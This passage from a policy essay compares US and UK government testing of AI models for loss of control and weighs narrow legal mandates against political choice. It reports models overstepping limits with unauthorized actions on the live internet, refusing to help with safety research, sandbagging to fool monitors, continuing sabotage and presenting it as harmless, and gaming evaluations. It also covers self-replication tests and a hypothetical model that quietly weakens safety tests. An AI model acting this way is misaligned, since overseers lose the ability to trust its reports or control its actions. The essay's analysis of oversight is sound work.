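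No study earned a "reasonable" grade on whether its result would hold outside the experiment. In one study of 16 models, for example, harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal. Such an experiment can show that a model is able to resist shutdown, but it gives a poor idea of how often the model would do so in actual use. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never get much better evidence about the most dangerous properties, since nobody should release a model to find out whether it escapes.

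This gives the drafters of 2023 a reasonable excuse. All 19 studies date from 2024 or 2025. The review concentrated on recent work, but an official listing deception tests in October 2023 clearly had less research to draw on. The excuse is weaker for the June 2026 order. Uuk and colleagues also warn regulators against demanding the same standard of proof for every risk, because a danger with complicated causes will look less well established than an equally serious one with simple causes.

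### Newer evidence

The review covers only studies found by August 2025, and some of the evidence it says was missing has since turned up by accident. On July 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own hacking tests had attacked real people and organizations. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that some agents did this even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed similar cases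 the same day as AISI.

These results are not open to the objection that they might not hold outside the laboratory. They are still a poor basis for estimating how common such behavior is in general, because AISI's figure comes from a single challenge and mostly from one model.

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show that the measurements are still unsettled. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In September, AISI reported that Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both findings could be true, since a model can improve on average and get worse in one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

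An official would therefore be right to distrust any single result. But officials in London compared several models on behavior relevant to loss of control, so the difficulty of measuring such behavior can't be the main reason the 2026 order in Washington left that hazard out.

### Skill and habit at the UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI is a useful comparison for CAISI because both work by agreement with developers. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". The British government set it up in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Like CAISI, it was originally called the AI Safety Institute and has since dropped "safety" from its name, but it still tests for loss of control.

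AISI had examined more than 30 systems by December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, covers hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, effects on society, and models' ability to work alone and to evade human control. Two sets of results are relevant to loss of control.

The first concerns self-replication. AISI's tests include passing the identity checks needed for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and AISI points out that even a perfect score would not mean a model would try to replicate on its own.

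The second concerns sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that reasoned about underperforming without being told to, and found none. It did find a few that noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what models had written down, so it could have missed a model that left such reasoning unwritten.

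In April 2026 AISI published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which reports tests that closely resemble the Ohio company's situation. AISI staff placed four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. No model sabotaged the research unprompted. The staff then gave each model a task history in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would correct the problem or carry on.

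| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Presented its work as harmless while reasoning about sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |

The last column covers only cases where a model continued the sabotage and the history it received included reasoning about it. This could happen at a company if one model took over a task from another. AISI is not sure why Mythos Preview hid its sabotage so much more often.

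All four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when the testers asked them to. This counts against the review's low rating for situational awareness. It also weakens AISI's reassuring result, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

AISI obtained these results with Anthropic's cooperation, so a lack of compulsory powers does not explain why CAISI's published work deals mainly with capability and misuse. Differences in staff and experience probably explain part of it. AISI's technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, about as many people as Rasser counted in all of CAISI in 2026. AISI could also build its sabotage tests on earlier rounds. In one of these, in November 2025, it also found no sabotage, but found that two models often refused to help with safety research.

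CAISI could draw on some of that experience. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, and in July 2026 they carried out a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, that covered hacking.

Skill also depends on earlier political choices. The UK government pays for research on loss of control and made AISI responsible for tracking that hazard. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's institute also has loss of control in its mandate, whereas CAISI concentrates on CBRN and hacking. Governments hire people to work on the hazards they care about, and those people keep testing for the same hazards. Skill and habit therefore better explain why a narrow focus lasts than how it began.

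The British example is limited evidence because CAISI may have run similar tests without publishing them, and the April tests covered only one developer's models. AISI also needs to repeat its tests often. In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in them had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", but seven months later AISI was investigating attacks on real people.

When testing depends on the developer's consent, some evidence also stays with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company. The most worrying behavior appeared only during that internal use. An outside tester with a month's access to the model might never have seen it. If the company didn't want to share its internal records,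 officials could get them only under a law that covers internal deployment, so the law's limits matter a great deal here.

### The case for narrow mandates

Someone could accept all of this and still think that governments should test only for hacking and weapons.

An agency that stays close to the harm its statute names is less likely to lose in court. European law imposes a related constraint. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging whether a required evaluation is suitable by how realistic, rigorous and specific to the risk it is, and by how well it detects changes in performance. A hacking test on real software does well by these standards, while a deception test set in an invented office is less realistic.

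This argument applies only to compulsory tests, since a developer can consent to a deception test just as it can to a hacking test, even if it is less willing. Even for compulsory tests, Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to testing until evaluators have adequate confidence in their risk estimate, and a score that the model may have lowered on purpose doesn't justify much confidence.

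Hacking is also easier to grade. An agent either retrieves the hidden answer or does not, whereas two examiners may disagree about whether a model lied or made a mistake when it misreported its work. AISI had this problem with sandbagging. Its monitors sometimes confused deliberate failures with honest errors, which are more common on difficult tasks. But an unambiguous score can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

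An official could also abuse a broad mandate to test for "deception" by asking a model about a disputed election and calling the answers he disliked deceptive. A hacking benchmark would be much harder to misuse this way. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, developers have good reason to take this risk seriously. But narrow legal grounds did not stop Commerce Secretary Lutnick from cutting off every foreigner's access to two models in June. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would probably protect developers better than a short list of hazards. A law could also give officials no excuse to ask about elections by defining model deception narrowly, as misleading developers, operators or testers about what the model can do or has done.

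The best argument for narrow mandates is that hacking ability matters for loss of control too. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking, it called for safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. Hacking tests also exposed the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. If a model might break out through a computer network, its hacking score is a reasonable place for a government to start.

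But some harmful behavior requires no hacking. Suppose a model solves only 5 of 40 hacking tasks, well below a threshold of 20, and its developer has it write safety tests for the next model. If it writes 2,000 tests and quietly weakens one in every hundred, changing only files it already has permission to edit, the developer ends up with 20 faulty tests.

AISI's sabotage results suggest that this concern applies in practice. Mythos Preview, the best of the four models at hacking, also had the highest rate of continued sabotage, which partly supports the narrow approach. But a hacking threshold set just below Mythos Preview's score would have missed both models that continued sabotage in 3% or 4% of cases. A tester who assumed that newer models are worse would also have been wrong about Opus 4.7, which never continued sabotage. Four models from one developer are too few to establish a pattern,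 but they do show that a hacking score is a poor substitute for a behavior test.

### Excluded hazards and ignored ones

A hazard may go unevaluated because officials lack the legal authority to ask about it or because they choose not to. If an official who wanted to ask could do so without exceeding her authority, the law did not cause the gap. The table applies this test to some of the main omissions.

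| Omission | Does the law exclude it? | Likely main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception by an American company's internal model, under emergency economic powers | Yes | IEEPA requires a foreign threat |
| Help with biological weapons, in the cloud-computing rule | Only under the existing emergency | The law, and the choice not to declare a second emergency |
| Reports of a harmless escape, under the state laws | Usually | Legislators' choice of wording |
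| An internal model, under the EU AI Act | Disputed | The market trigger and the research exemption |
| Deception, in the 2023 interim list of test results | No | The drafters' choice, and immature tests |
| Whether a model would copy itself abroad, in the June 2026 export case | No | Apparently nobody asked |
| Loss of control, in the 2026 benchmark | No | Political priorities and agencies' skills |

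The first row is the clearest case of a hazard excluded by law. Neither better tests nor a more sympathetic president would help the official in that case.

Loss of control, in the last row, is the clearest case of a hazard that officials were legally free to examine but left out. Trump could have added it to the benchmark in one sentence, without action by Congress.

In the state laws, the narrowing is both a legal limit and a political choice. California's emergency office cannot require a report of every escape that hurts nobody, so its staff face a legal limit. But legislators chose that limit when they wrote the law, and the first version of New York's law was broader. Once such a choice is in a statute, it binds later officials, even those who would have chosen differently.

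The law also tends to exclude models more firmly than it excludes behaviors. Officials who can examine a model at all can often find a lawful reason to ask whether it deceives its testers, but they have a much harder time examining a model that an American company never sells or shows to a foreigner. A president could fix most of the gap in behaviors by instructing the agencies that already test models. Reaching the excluded models would take either a new statute or a developer willing to open its internal records.
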